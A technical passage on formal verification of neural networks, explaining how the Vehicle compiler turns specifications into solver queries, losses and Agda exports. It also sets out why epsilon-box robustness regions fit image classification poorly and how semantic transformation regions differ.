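Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Efficient compilation of expressive problem space specifications to neural network solvers*, describe an algorithm for this, and they revised the paper in 2026. One of their examples applies a network to a₀ + a₁ and a₀ − a₁, where a₀ and a₁ are the user's variables. Writing x₀ and x₁ for the network's inputs gives two equations:

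x₀ = a₀ + a₁  and  x₁ = a₀ − a₁.

Adding them gives x₀ + x₁ = 2a₀, and subtracting them gives x₀ − x₁ = 2a₁. The solution is

a₀ = (x₀ + x₁)/2  and  a₁ = (x₀ − x₁)/2.

The compiler can now replace a₀ and a₁ wherever they occur. If the property covers values of a₀ and a₁ between 0 and 1, the query must include the constraints 0 ≤ x₀ + x₁ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ x₀ − x₁ ≤ 2.

These constraints describe a square rotated by 45°, with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). Computing the range of each input separately gives 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, a box with twice the area. Half of that box corresponds to no permitted values. For example, the point x₀ = 0, x₁ = 1 would need a₁ = −0.5.

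### When there are too few equations

The method in that example is Gaussian elimination, the usual way to solve simultaneous linear equations. It needs enough equations. Suppose a network has a single input, x₀ = a₀ + a₁, and a₀ and a₁ again lie between 0 and 1. The equation can remove one variable, since a₀ = x₀ − a₁, which leaves

0 ≤ x₀ − a₁ ≤ 1  and  0 ≤ a₁ ≤ 1.

No equation is left for a₁. Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes a variable using inequalities instead. It first sorts them into lower and upper bounds on a₁. The lower bounds are 0 and x₀ − 1, and the upper bounds are 1 and x₀. A suitable a₁ exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound, which gives four conditions. Two of them, 0 ≤ 1 and x₀ − 1 ≤ x₀, always hold. The other two are 0 ≤ x₀ and x₀ − 1 ≤ 1, so the result is

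0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 2.

In the terms of the middle lemma, the elimination has computed e(M) exactly. Here M is the set of permitted pairs (a₀, a₁), e adds the two numbers, and every x₀ from 0 to 2 is the sum of some permitted pair. Elimination is exact whenever e is linear and linear inequalities describe M. The input region then includes every case that the requirement covers, and every vector in it represents such a case.

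Removing a variable can increase the number of inequalities. If the variable has ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds, removing it produces a hundred inequalities, and removing the next variable starts from those.

Published descriptions of *Vehicle* differ on whether the compiler does this. The *Vehicle* paper by Daggitt and colleagues names both Gaussian and Fourier–Motzkin elimination. In the 2024 version of their compilation paper, the algorithm uses Fourier–Motzkin when it finds no equation. In the 2026 revision, it stops with an error if a single number has no equation. The one-input example would then fail to compile, although the user could avoid the error by writing the property about the sum itself, with limits of 0 and 2.

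### From a property to a tree of queries

The compiler first expands the user's definitions, so the car's property becomes one formula about the readings x and x′. Since a query describes a counterexample, the compiler replaces "all readings satisfy the property" with "some readings violate the property" and records the switch. It then moves the negation inwards until only comparisons remain. The car's readings violate the property when both lie within 3.25 metres of the centre line and either v ≤ −1.25 or v ≥ 1.25, where v is y + 2x − x′.

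The compiler turns this formula into a list of proto-queries, which are unfinished queries that may still contain the user's variables. A solution to any one of them is a violation of the property. The compiler joins the lists from the two sides of an "or". For an "and", it combines each proto-query on one side with each one on the other, so lists of two and three proto-queries produce a list of six.

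To keep the list short, the compiler merges two proto-queries when the user's variables have the same solutions in both, leaving one proto-query with an "or" inside it. It can merge the two alternatives for the car because they use the same scaling. In an example from the 2024 version, the property is that, for some a and b, either g(a, b) ≥ 5 or f(a + b) ≥ 0. The compiler needs two proto-queries here because the inputs of g determine both a and b, while the input of f determines only their sum. Most solvers don't accept arbitrary mixtures of "and" and "or", so for those solvers the compiler splits any remaining alternatives into separate queries at the end. The car property therefore becomes two queries.

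For each application of a network, the compiler creates new variables for the network's inputs and outputs. It equates the input variables with the expressions the user supplied, and replaces the application with the output variables. For the car, the equations are x₀ = (x + 4)/8 and x₁ = (x′ + 4)/8.

Applications can sit inside one another, as in g(0.5 + f(a), g(0, a)), so the compiler works from the inside out:

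- f receives x₀ = a and returns y₀.
- The inner g receives x₁ = 0 and x₂ = a and returns y₁.
- The outer g receives x₃ = 0.5 + y₀ and x₄ = y₁ and returns y₂.

Eliminating the variable a leaves x₂ = x₀. The result is a single query that uses f once and g twice, which requires VNN-LIB 2.0.

Conditional expressions can contain further logic. One test case in the 2024 version requires 0.5 to be at most a number that is 0 if f(a) ≥ 1 for all a and 1 otherwise. The compiler moves the "if" outwards, which gives two comparisons, 0.5 ≤ 0 and 0.5 ≤ 1. Only the second is true, so the property reduces to f(a) < 1 for some a.

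Large inputs need different handling. Local robustness for an image applies the network to c + p, where c is a fixed image and p is a change whose entries lie between −ε and ε. If x is the network's input, the equation x = c + p becomes 3,072 separate equations for a CIFAR-10 image, one for each entry. The compiler would have to solve each one and search the whole formula for each variable, and the formula also grows with the size of the image.

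To avoid this, the compiler keeps a hierarchy of variables for each tensor, with one for the whole tensor, others for its slices, and so on down to single numbers. It works with the largest piece it can and moves to smaller ones only when the property refers to them. Here it solves one equation, p = x − c, which turns the limits on p into c − ε ≤ x ≤ c + ε in every coordinate, the ε-box.

The compiler eliminates the user's variables one by one, starting with the innermost quantifier. For each variable, it looks for an equation that contains the variable, solves it for that variable and substitutes the result into the rest of the proto-query. If a tensor has no equation as a whole, the compiler looks for equations for its parts.

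A specification that compares two ACAS Xu scores may apply the network twice to the same aircraft data. If the compiler created new variables for each use, the solver would have to handle two copies of the network, with up to 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU sides instead of 2³⁰⁰. The compiler can't always tell from the text of the specification that two uses are the same. In "f(x) = f(y) and x = y", for example, they look different until it has solved for x and y. It therefore waits until after elimination to group the applications whose inputs are equal, and then gives each group one set of variables.

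Some properties combine several quantified statements, such as "f(a) > 0 for all a, or f(b) < −5 for some b". The compiler keeps the outer "and"s and "or"s as a tree with a set of queries at each leaf, and marks the leaves that it negated at the start. A marked leaf is true if none of its queries has a solution, and an unmarked leaf is true if at least one does. *Vehicle* calls the solver as needed and combines the answers to decide whether the original property holds. In this example, if the solver shows that no a gives f(a) ≤ 0, the property is true regardless of the second statement.

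### How long compilation takes

In the evaluation by Daggitt and colleagues, the ACAS Xu specification compiled to 42 queries in 0.470 seconds. For networks with between 100 and 6,000 inputs, compile time grew linearly with the number of inputs. No compiler could do better for a region that bounds every input, because writing down the bounds takes time proportional to their number. CIFAR-10 images fall within the tested range of input sizes, but a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, about 25 times the largest size tested.

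Solving the queries usually takes far longer than producing them. According to Vehicle's manual, verification can take hours or days. Fast compilation doesn't make a hard query easier to solve, but unlike CAISAR's method, elimination at least adds nothing to the network.

### Properties that do not compile

The equations must be linear, so they can multiply variables by constants but not by each other. Daggitt and colleagues give the example

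```
forall a . f [a * a * a] ! 0 >= 0
```

which the compiler rejects. Every real number is the cube of exactly one real number, so this property just requires f never to be negative, and a person could write the correct query in a minute. An inverse exists, but linear algebra can't find it. A logarithmic scale for distance would fail for the same reason, as would a step that turns an angle into its sine and cosine. The rule also applies to conditions. The manual's examples include a property restricted to values with x · x > 2, which fails even though the network receives x unchanged.

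This limits the use of *Vehicle* for physical systems, because the laws of physics are often non-linear. In their 2025 slides, Daggitt and colleagues propose connecting solvers that accept non-linear constraints.

The compiler also rejects properties with alternating quantifiers. An example is the property that for every y there is an x with f(x) = y, which means the network can produce every possible output. Its negation is that some y differs from f(x) for every x. A solver can search for the y, but it can't check the "for every x" condition inside that search. Rewriting the property doesn't help because the alternation is part of its meaning. Two quantifiers side by side are fine because the compiler can put them in separate leaves of the tree. For both kinds of rejection, *Vehicle* runs an extra type-checking pass to show the user which part of the specification caused it.

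Some properties compile but don't suit every verifier. Methods that propagate bounds through a network take regions of particular shapes, often boxes, while the region for a₀ + a₁ and a₀ − a₁ is a tilted square. Daggitt and colleagues leave open how to explain such a mismatch in terms of the user's specification.

The algebra also assumes exact real numbers. Suppose the car's software computes (x + 4)/8 in single precision. If x is a billionth of a metre, x + 4 rounds to 4, so the network receives 0.5, just as it does when x is zero. The inverse, 8x₀ − 4, returns zero in both cases. This error is harmless, but it shows that the two formulas are not exact inverses on a real machine, and a proof with a very small margin could depend on the difference.

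### Counterexamples in the user's units

When a solver finds a violation, it returns values for the network's inputs and outputs. For the car, suppose it returns x₀ = 0.9, x₁ = 0.4 and y = −5. These values satisfy the second of the two queries, since −5 + 14.4 − 3.2 = 6.2, which is above the limit of 5.25. However, they mean little to an engineer in this form.

The solutions from the elimination step convert the network inputs, 0.9 and 0.4, back to metres. The current reading is 8 × 0.9 − 4 = 3.2 metres and the previous one is 8 × 0.4 − 4 = −0.8 metres. The reading has moved four metres in one time step, to the edge of the road. Φ requires a velocity change between −8.45 and −5.95, so the controller's output of −5 is too weak. An engineer can replay this case in a simulator.

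If the compiler used Fourier–Motzkin elimination, it has to choose a value for each variable it eliminated that way. For example, if x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and the counterexample has x₀ = 1.3, a₁ can be anything from 0.3 to 1. Choosing a₁ = 0.5 gives a₀ = 0.8, but any other permitted value would work equally well because the network receives the same input.

*Vehicle* stores the converted values in a folder for each property, under the variables of the original specification. The conversion always succeeds in exact arithmetic, but it can fail for a sentence encoder.

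### A training loss from the same text

When verification finds a counterexample, the network often needs more training. Networks seldom learn a property like Φ from data alone, so developers add a loss, a number that measures how badly the network violates the property, and adjust the weights to reduce it. *Vehicle* generates this loss from the specification.

For the readings x = 3.2 and x′ = −0.8 and an output of y = −5, the quantity y + 2x − x′ is 2.2, which exceeds 1.25 by 0.95. If the loss is this excess, it falls steadily as the output moves towards −5.95, which provides a slope for gradient descent to follow, whereas a result of just "false" would not.

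The rules that turn logical statements into such numbers are called differentiable logics, and *Vehicle* supports several. In product logic, 0 stands for true and 1 for false. "A or B" becomes the product AB, and "A and B" becomes A + B − AB. If A is 0.2 and B is 0.5, the "or" scores 0.1 and the "and" scores 0.6. The "or" is closer to true, as expected, because it is easier to satisfy.

Without a common source, a developer would write the property three times, for training, verification and the proof about the whole system. Daggitt and colleagues object that only an informal judgement would then connect the three versions. If the training code scaled the readings differently from the query, for example, the network could learn the training version perfectly and still fail verification, and the developer might blame the network.

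"For all" is the hardest part to turn into a loss, because a program can't evaluate infinitely many readings. *Vehicle* samples readings and combines the results. The function printed in the *Vehicle* paper uses ten pairs of readings between −4 and 4 metres. A network can satisfy the property on all ten pairs and violate it on another, so a loss of zero doesn't prove that the property holds, and the developer still has to run the solver.

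The printed function also seems to contain a mistake. It multiplies the penalty for values of y + 2x − x′ below −1.25 by how far the readings fall outside the permitted range. That distance is zero for every reading the property covers, so for those readings the function would not penalize values that are too low. The mistake may affect only the printed example, but users would be unlikely to notice a similar one because *Vehicle* normally hides the function from them. Such an error wastes training time but doesn't make a bad network pass, since the solver checks the final network against separately generated queries.

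### What the soundness proof covers

Daggitt and colleagues defined formal meanings for *Vehicle*'s core language, loss functions and solver queries. They report Agda proofs that both translations are sound and that the loss and the queries are logically equivalent, so developers verify the same property they trained for.

The result for queries replaces the middle lemma. A general proof about the translation covers every specification that compiles, including the car's, so nobody has to write the scaled version of the car's property in Agda and prove that it implies the version in metres.

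The result for losses is harder to interpret, because training uses samples. The 2025 slides suggest requiring soundness for a sampled "for all" only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, still lists what soundness means and how to treat quantifiers as open research questions. The Agda proof can't guarantee that a low loss on ten samples means the property holds.

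The proofs also use rational numbers, so they don't cover floating-point rounding errors. They don't cover the export to theorem provers either. Daggitt and colleagues give a separate pen-and-paper argument for that translation in their 2026 paper on interactive provers, assuming that the type-checker and other parts of the compiler are correct.

They also acknowledge that anyone who relies on an exported property has to trust the *Vehicle* compiler, which has about 60,000 lines of Haskell for training and verification. They consider the risk of a mismatch low because the language is small. A machine-checked link to the solver queries may now be easier to build, since Roy and colleagues have formalised VNN-LIB 2.0 in Agda and intend their work as a basis for proofs about such compilers.

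### Passing the result to a theorem prover

The proof that the car never leaves the road needs Φ in metres, so *Vehicle* exports the original specification, including `normalise`, to Agda rather than the scaled queries.

The exported file declares the network as a postulate, a name with a type but no definition. Agda can check proofs that use the network's stated property, but it can't run the network or access its internals. That property is enough to prove the third lemma, which holds for every function that satisfies Φ.

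The translation to Agda is nearly word for word, except that Agda distinguishes truth values, which a program can compute, from propositions, which need a proof. A condition such as x ≤ 0 inside an "if" can be a truth value, but a statement about the network's output for all inputs has to be a proposition, because Agda has no network to evaluate. To spare machine-learning users this distinction, *Vehicle*'s language has a single type for both, so the exporter infers which form each expression needs.

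Agda also lacks a standard representation of real numbers, so the exporter uses rationals instead. Daggitt and colleagues consider this sound unless the network contains functions such as tanh. A ReLU network with rational weights gives rational outputs for rational inputs, but tanh generally doesn't.

The property itself needs evidence from outside Agda. People who work with interactive provers recheck their proofs constantly, so running the solver again each time would be far too slow. But developers also retrain networks, so it would be unsafe to trust an old result indefinitely. *Vehicle* handles both problems with a cache. During verification, it saves the queries, the results, and the locations and hashes of the specification, network and dataset files. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes it.

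According to Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP*, the exported Agda file contains a macro, a small program that runs while Agda checks the proof. The macro calls *Vehicle* to hash the files again and compare the results with the cache. If they match, Agda accepts the earlier result without running the solver. If someone has retrained the network, the check fails and Agda rejects the proof about the car.

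Moving or renaming a file also makes the check fail, which is inconvenient but safe. Undetected changes to the network are less safe. Agda runs the macro only when it first checks the exported file or when that file changes, so it can miss a change to the network during a session. *Vehicle* also reads the network from disk repeatedly while it verifies a property, and doesn't detect changes made during the run.

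If the user exports without a cache, Agda receives the property as another postulate and accepts it without a check. Rocq, which has much better libraries for real analysis, offers the same choice between assuming the property and checking it against the cache. The exports to Isabelle and Imandra don't use the cache, so users have to check for themselves that the network they have is still the one they verified.

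## Images: what a box around the pixels contains and leaves out

An engineer can write down exactly which cases the requirement covers for the car and the aircraft, but nobody can do that for "photographs of a cat". The difficulty is in describing M. The embedding function is rarely a problem, since for an image it does little more than resize the picture and rescale each pixel's brightness. In place of a description of M, researchers usually draw an ε-box around each of a few hundred labelled photographs.

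### Why the box became the default

The box came from research on attacks. Noise too faint for a person to see can change a classifier's answer from panda to gibbon, and researchers wanted proof that no such noise exists for a given picture. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) explain in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that the size of the change was originally limited to keep it invisible. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) gave an early guarantee for a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. They proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could raise the error rate above 35%.

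Such a property needs only a picture, its label and a number. Cordeiro and colleagues show an example with 792 inputs and ten classes. The definition takes one line of mathematics, and a script can write the couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Boxes also suit verifiers that propagate bounds, because a box is a lower and an upper bound on every input. Ladner and colleagues use one digit image with one ε as their example of a competition instance.

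Code meant to keep an attack inside a box can fail to do so. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) examines an attack on a classifier that Fort helped design. The attack was supposed to stay within 8/255 of the original picture, but each of its 20 rounds measured that limit from the previous round's output. The largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255. The attack had apparently reduced the classifier's accuracy to almost zero, but it did so with pictures far outside the intended box. Its developers confirmed the mistake.

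### A one-pixel shift and a brighter picture

Take one row of a grey-scale photograph in which a pale post stands in front of a dark hedge, with brightness from 0 to 255:

40  40  200  200  200  40  40

If the camera turns slightly, everything moves one pixel to the right:

40  40  40  200  200  200  40

Two of the seven pixels have changed, each by 160 levels. A box with ε = 1/255 allows each pixel to change by one level, and a box with ε = 8/255, the standard size in attack benchmarks for CIFAR-10, allows eight. The change is therefore 20 times what even the larger box allows, although a person sees the same post.

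Changing the brightness has a similar effect. Making the original picture 10% brighter changes 40 to 44 and 200 to 220, so the post becomes 20 levels brighter and the picture falls outside both boxes. The larger box contains brightening of up to 4%, and the smaller one up to 0.5%.

A wider box doesn't solve the problem. To include the shifted row, ε has to be 160 levels, the whole difference between the two shades. The box then includes every picture that can be drawn in those two shades, so a network that gives one answer across the box gives that answer whatever the picture shows. Even at half that width, the box includes a uniform grey of 120, with no post.

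The same thing happens with real photographs. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) altered a picture of a rose hip from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Random noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation each moved some pixel value by 240/255, and the fruit stayed recognisable. Another change of the same size turned the picture into a different class, so any ε large enough to allow the harmless changes also allows the harmful one.

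### Digits that change while the certified answer stays the same

In an ordinary adversarial example, the picture still shows the same thing but the network's output changes. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for small changes that do the reverse, altering what people see but not the network's output. They called the resulting images invariance-based adversarial examples. A year later, in a paper discussed below, the same researchers extended the work to a network with a robustness proof.

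They chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which networks had become robust in boxes of substantial size. The method for boxes has three steps:

1. Take a test image, such as a 1, and collect training images of a digit that it could plausibly become, such as a 7 or a 4.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those training images slightly, and find the version closest to the test image.
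3. Move every pixel of the test image towards that version by at most ε.

The method does not use the network under test. For *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), one member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a digit other than the original.

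| How the digits were altered | ε | Share that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatically | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

The network with a proof came from another group. Its certificate guarantees the correct digit for at least 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits altered automatically with ε = 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the digits altered by hand, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about the rate for guessing among ten digits.

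These numbers are close to what a network whose output never changed would get, since people changed their answers on 37% and 88% of the digits. The proof is mathematically correct, but when a certified box around a 3 contains a picture that people read as a 5, the proof guarantees that the network will classify that picture as a 3.

Training for robustness seems to make this worse. Among altered digits that had changed people's answers, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% at ε = 0.3 and 51% at ε = 0.4. A network trained on attacked images with ε = 0.3 agreed on 0% and 16%, respectively. But in the 2019 version of the study, the undefended network also failed on every such digit, so for boxes this comparison depends on the later paper.

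Tramèr and colleagues also explain how a network can be this insensitive and still score well on the test set. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, and ambiguous pictures between two digits never occur in the data, so crude features are enough to classify them. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8. Jacobsen and colleagues give an extreme case, a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white. Most changes below 0.5 have no effect on it, but pictures of a 1 and a 4 can become identical after this step.

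Training can reduce the problem. Networks also trained on slightly rotated and shifted digits matched human labels more often, though at large ε they still did worse than an undefended network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports fairly high robustness to both kinds of attack when training includes both at once. People had to label the training images because the earlier algorithm didn't label its own output correctly.

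A change of 0.4 is large, equal to 102 of 255 brightness levels. At 0.5, the box around any picture contains a blank grey one. Researchers used such large boxes on MNIST because networks could pass the test. The result doesn't show that much smaller boxes have the same fault.

### Photographs at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested a perturbation size that researchers treat as small, ε = 8/255. They trained the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier of its time and attacked it on all 10,000 test images. It still classified 73.71% of them correctly. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 altered images that it had misclassified.

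An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four people named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In about 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, often because the picture now clearly showed something else. The others showed no clear object. The team estimated that people would score about 90% on the whole attacked test set, so a network that scored 100% would be giving some answers that people reject.

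Only three raters, all from the team, judged the images, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people sometimes misread the originals. The count of 727 may also be too low, because nobody examined the altered versions of the other 7,371 images and the attack searched only for images that fool the network. It would not have found an image that looks like a different animal to people while the network's answer stays the same, which is the case that matters on MNIST.

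Fort gives two informal examples at the same ε. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly saw a road in an altered picture of a house and a mountain in an altered picture of the sea. The attacked network had switched to the same classes. If a verifier returned such a picture as a counterexample, retraining the network to reject it would be a mistake.

Some verification benchmarks use a size of 1/255, which makes the box one-eighth as wide. None of these experiments tested a box that small, but changing each pixel by at most one brightness level seems unlikely to turn a picture of a house into a picture of a road.

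### The data manifold

Researchers call the inputs that a network will meet in use the data manifold. For a camera on a car, it includes images of streets in rain and at dusk, and excludes almost every possible arrangement of pixels. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover only the manifold, because there is no reason to require particular behaviour elsewhere. The boxes around dataset images are an attempt to approximate it.

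Casadio and colleagues contrast images with sentences, describing every point in image space as a valid image. This is true in the sense that a screen can display any list of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. A person can therefore look at a verifier's counterexample, which is impossible for most vectors in a sentence encoder's space.

A box around a black pixel extends to negative brightness, which no screen can display. The *Vehicle* specification that Cordeiro and colleagues print excludes these values with a condition called `validImage`, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Ordinary image files also store only whole brightness levels, while a verifier checks all the values between them. A counterexample with a pixel at 117.4 can't come from such a file, and it may no longer be a counterexample after rounding.

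Even if the box contained only whole pixel levels, it would be an unrepresentative sample of the manifold. With ε = 1/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can go down one level, stay the same or go up one. That gives up to 3³⁰⁷² different files, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Casadio and colleagues cite coverage of a large set of unseen inputs as an advantage of box proofs, but here all of those inputs are the same photograph with changes too small to see. They don't include the photograph shifted by one pixel, and almost certainly don't include a new photograph of the same cat. A union of such boxes can therefore contain an enormous number of vectors and practically none of the pictures that the network will receive.

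### The search for a better measure of change

Euclidean distance, the most common alternative way to measure a change to an image, also fails. It is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a photograph labelled "tennis ball". Removing the ball, which leaves a strawberry as the main object, is a change of length 23.2, smaller than an almost invisible change of length 24.3.

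Tramèr and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. They call a distance aligned with human labels if, for any picture, every picture with the same label is closer than every picture with a different one. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify any new picture perfectly by finding the nearest example. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem.

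*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that distances learned by neural networks are closer to human judgements of similarity than pixel distances are. Mangal and colleagues object to using learned distances in a certificate, because an attacker could fool the classifier and the network that measures similarity at the same time.

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second network. For a picture x, they take the directions u that lead from x towards training images of other classes. A change δ is dangerous if it goes far in one of these directions, compared with the distance g(u) at which the label is expected to change. The score of δ is the largest value of

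(δ · u) / g(u),

where δ · u is the distance that δ moves along u, and negative values count as zero. Random noise can be large without going far towards any other class, so it scores low. A change that blends in a picture of another fruit scores high. On ImageNet, low scores went to noise, blur and compression that preserved the label, even when the pixel changes were large.

This measure could also suit verification. With a fixed list of directions, limiting the score to ε is equivalent to a list of linear inequalities, δ · u ≤ ε g(u), which VNN-LIB can express. But each inequality involves every pixel, so the region is not a box. Muthukumar and colleagues also tested the measure with attacks rather than verifiers. The score depends on the training set, so a change towards something absent from the training images can receive a low score.

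### How far the defence of the box holds

Mangal and colleagues accept that people regard many pictures outside a box as equivalent to the one at its centre, but they defend the box as a minimal requirement. If a change that nobody can see alters a network's answer, the network is relying on something that people would consider irrelevant, which is a fault whatever else the full requirement includes. They also argue that general similarity of meaning cannot be specified formally, so requiring it would leave nothing to prove. They add that the box is a basis for verifying other properties, since the same methods can handle a range of rotation angles instead of pixel values.

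This is a good reason to take verification failures seriously, but a weaker reason to trust a pass, because a network can be stable under small changes to a photograph's pixels and still fail when the camera moves.

The box can also represent an attacker who may change every pixel by up to ε. Mangal and colleagues report the standard criticism that this attacker is both too weak and too strong. Real attackers have no reason to stay within ε, and few of them control every pixel. Some have fooled face recognition with printed eyeglasses and road-sign recognition with patches on the sign. Such attacks change a small part of the picture by a large amount, so a box certificate doesn't cover them. The box fits better when someone tampers with an image file and needs the changes to go unnoticed.

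Mangal and colleagues define verified robust accuracy as the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which there is also a proof over the box. They prove that this share is a lower bound on the network's accuracy under any attack that stays within the limit ε, provided that images of different classes are at least 2ε apart and the true label stays the same throughout each box.

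The MNIST experiment shows that the second assumption, though described as mild, can fail when the first looks safe. Images of two different digits usually have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so they differ there by close to 1, well above the 0.8 that ε = 0.4 requires. But people still changed their answers for images inside the boxes, so the certified 87% was not a lower bound on accuracy as people would judge it. At ε = 1/255 the second assumption is much more plausible, which makes the guarantee more useful.

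Mangal and colleagues also describe a way to avoid depending on dataset images. The system can run the proof on each picture as it arrives and decline to answer if the proof fails. If the proof succeeds, the network would have given the same answer before any tampering of size ε or less, though that answer may still be wrong. Speed is also a problem, because proofs for a small network could take five minutes per image in the 2021 competition. Mangal and colleagues therefore prefer to train networks so that a fast, rough method is enough.

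*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes natural changes to images as less studied than bounded pixel changes. It includes at least one benchmark for natural changes, in which a generative model produces slanted digits. That benchmark was still in the competition's main track in 2026.

### Whether robust networks see what people see

If robustness in a box made networks classify images more like people do, a certificate would be useful evidence about pictures outside the box too. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in ImageNet classifiers trained on attacked images with ε = 4/255. These networks had no certificates, only good results against strong attacks.

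The researchers took four of the classifiers and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. An image generator produced the pictures, so most contained something that looked like an object. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each of 1,008 pictures by choosing between the two networks' answers, for example "lion" and "race car".

Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed around it. The average had to be 50%, because every human choice matched exactly one of the two disagreeing networks, but no network did much better than the others, though one could have. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

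The results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative because these were not used to create the pictures. On average, they agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between a network's score under attack and its agreement with people, but 17 networks from the top of one leaderboard are a small and rather uniform sample, so a moderate link could have gone undetected.

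Reznik and colleagues don't regard this as a failure of robustness inside the box. Their images could lie anywhere, and training on boxes doesn't directly teach a network where the boundaries between classes should be outside them.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports a more favourable connection using a different measure, the number of dimensions in the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a concept. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, samples from the set for "a photo of a bedroom" look like pure noise to people. These sets have fewer dimensions in more robust networks, which the paper interprets as closer alignment with human perception. Both findings can be true, since a network may accept less noise as a bedroom and still confuse lions with race cars.

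## Images: regions over rotation, lighting, weather and camera position

An ε-box limits how much each pixel may change, so it leaves out most shifted, rotated or brightened versions of a photograph. A property can instead limit the transformation, covering every rotation angle between −10° and 10°, or every brightness factor between 0.9 and 1.1, however much the pixels change.

### A transformation in front of the network

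In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) generalized this construction. Let g be a transformation that takes a picture and some parameters, such as an angle, and returns a changed picture. For a fixed picture x, it becomes a function gₓ of the parameters alone. The verifier then checks f ∘ gₓ, which applies the network f to the changed picture. The input region is still a box, but its sides are ranges of angles or brightness factors.

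Adding a rotation step before a CIFAR-10 network replaces its 3,072 inputs with one, the rotation angle. Any counterexample is an angle, so anyone can rotate the photograph by that amount and look at the result. The ε-box is the special case in which every pixel value has its own parameter.

As with CAISAR's unit scaling, g has to be written as network layers. The query bounds one or two numbers, and the weights of the added layers encode the photograph, so checking 200 photographs requires 200 edited networks.

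M, the set of things the requirement covers, now consists of every version of x that g can produce from the permitted parameters. If the verifier can represent gₓ exactly, its proof covers every picture in M and no others. Whether it can do this depends on the transformation.

### Brightness and contrast

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, model a change in contrast and brightness by replacing each pixel value p with αp + β. Take the row from the previous section, with a pale post in front of a dark hedge:

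40  40  200  200  200  40  40

Let α range from 0.9 to 1.1 and β from −10 to 10. The dark pixels then lie between 26 and 54, and the light ones between 170 and 230. A box with these limits contains every version of the row that α and β can produce, but it also lets each pixel vary separately. The box therefore includes rows where the post has stripes, and rows where the post and hedge differ by anywhere from 116 to 204 levels. In the versions that α and β can produce, all the light pixels are equal, all the dark pixels are equal, and the difference is 160α, which lies between 144 and 176.

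The verifier can work with α and β directly, because αp + β is a weighted sum of them with weights p and 1. An ordinary linear layer computes this sum exactly.

No pixel can exceed the maximum value, so very bright pixels need one more step. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mohapatra and colleagues write the limit as ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1), where v is the pixel's value before the limit is applied. If v is 1.1, this gives 1.1 − 0.1 = 1, and if v is between 0 and 1, it leaves v unchanged. Verifiers already handle ReLU, so the layer is still exact.

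The same formula covers uniform haze, the simplest kind of weather, but rain and snow have no formula this short. Haze that mixes a share t of grey into every pixel gives (1 − t)p + t × grey, which is αp + β with α = 1 − t and β = t × grey. Real fog thickens with distance, so a better model would need the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

Hue, saturation and lightness can also be encoded in ReLU layers, because the three colour values change along straight segments as one of these parameters varies. Mohapatra and colleagues used hue to compare the two kinds of region on a small CIFAR-10 network. With an ε-box wide enough for the hue changes, the verifier proved an average of only 0.4° of the 360° colour circle. Letting the width differ from pixel to pixel raised this to 2.8°. Encoding hue in added ReLU layers raised it to 24°, and also splitting the range into smaller pieces raised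 it to 108°. The smallest hue change at which a search found a wrong answer averaged 118°, so a better verifier could add little.

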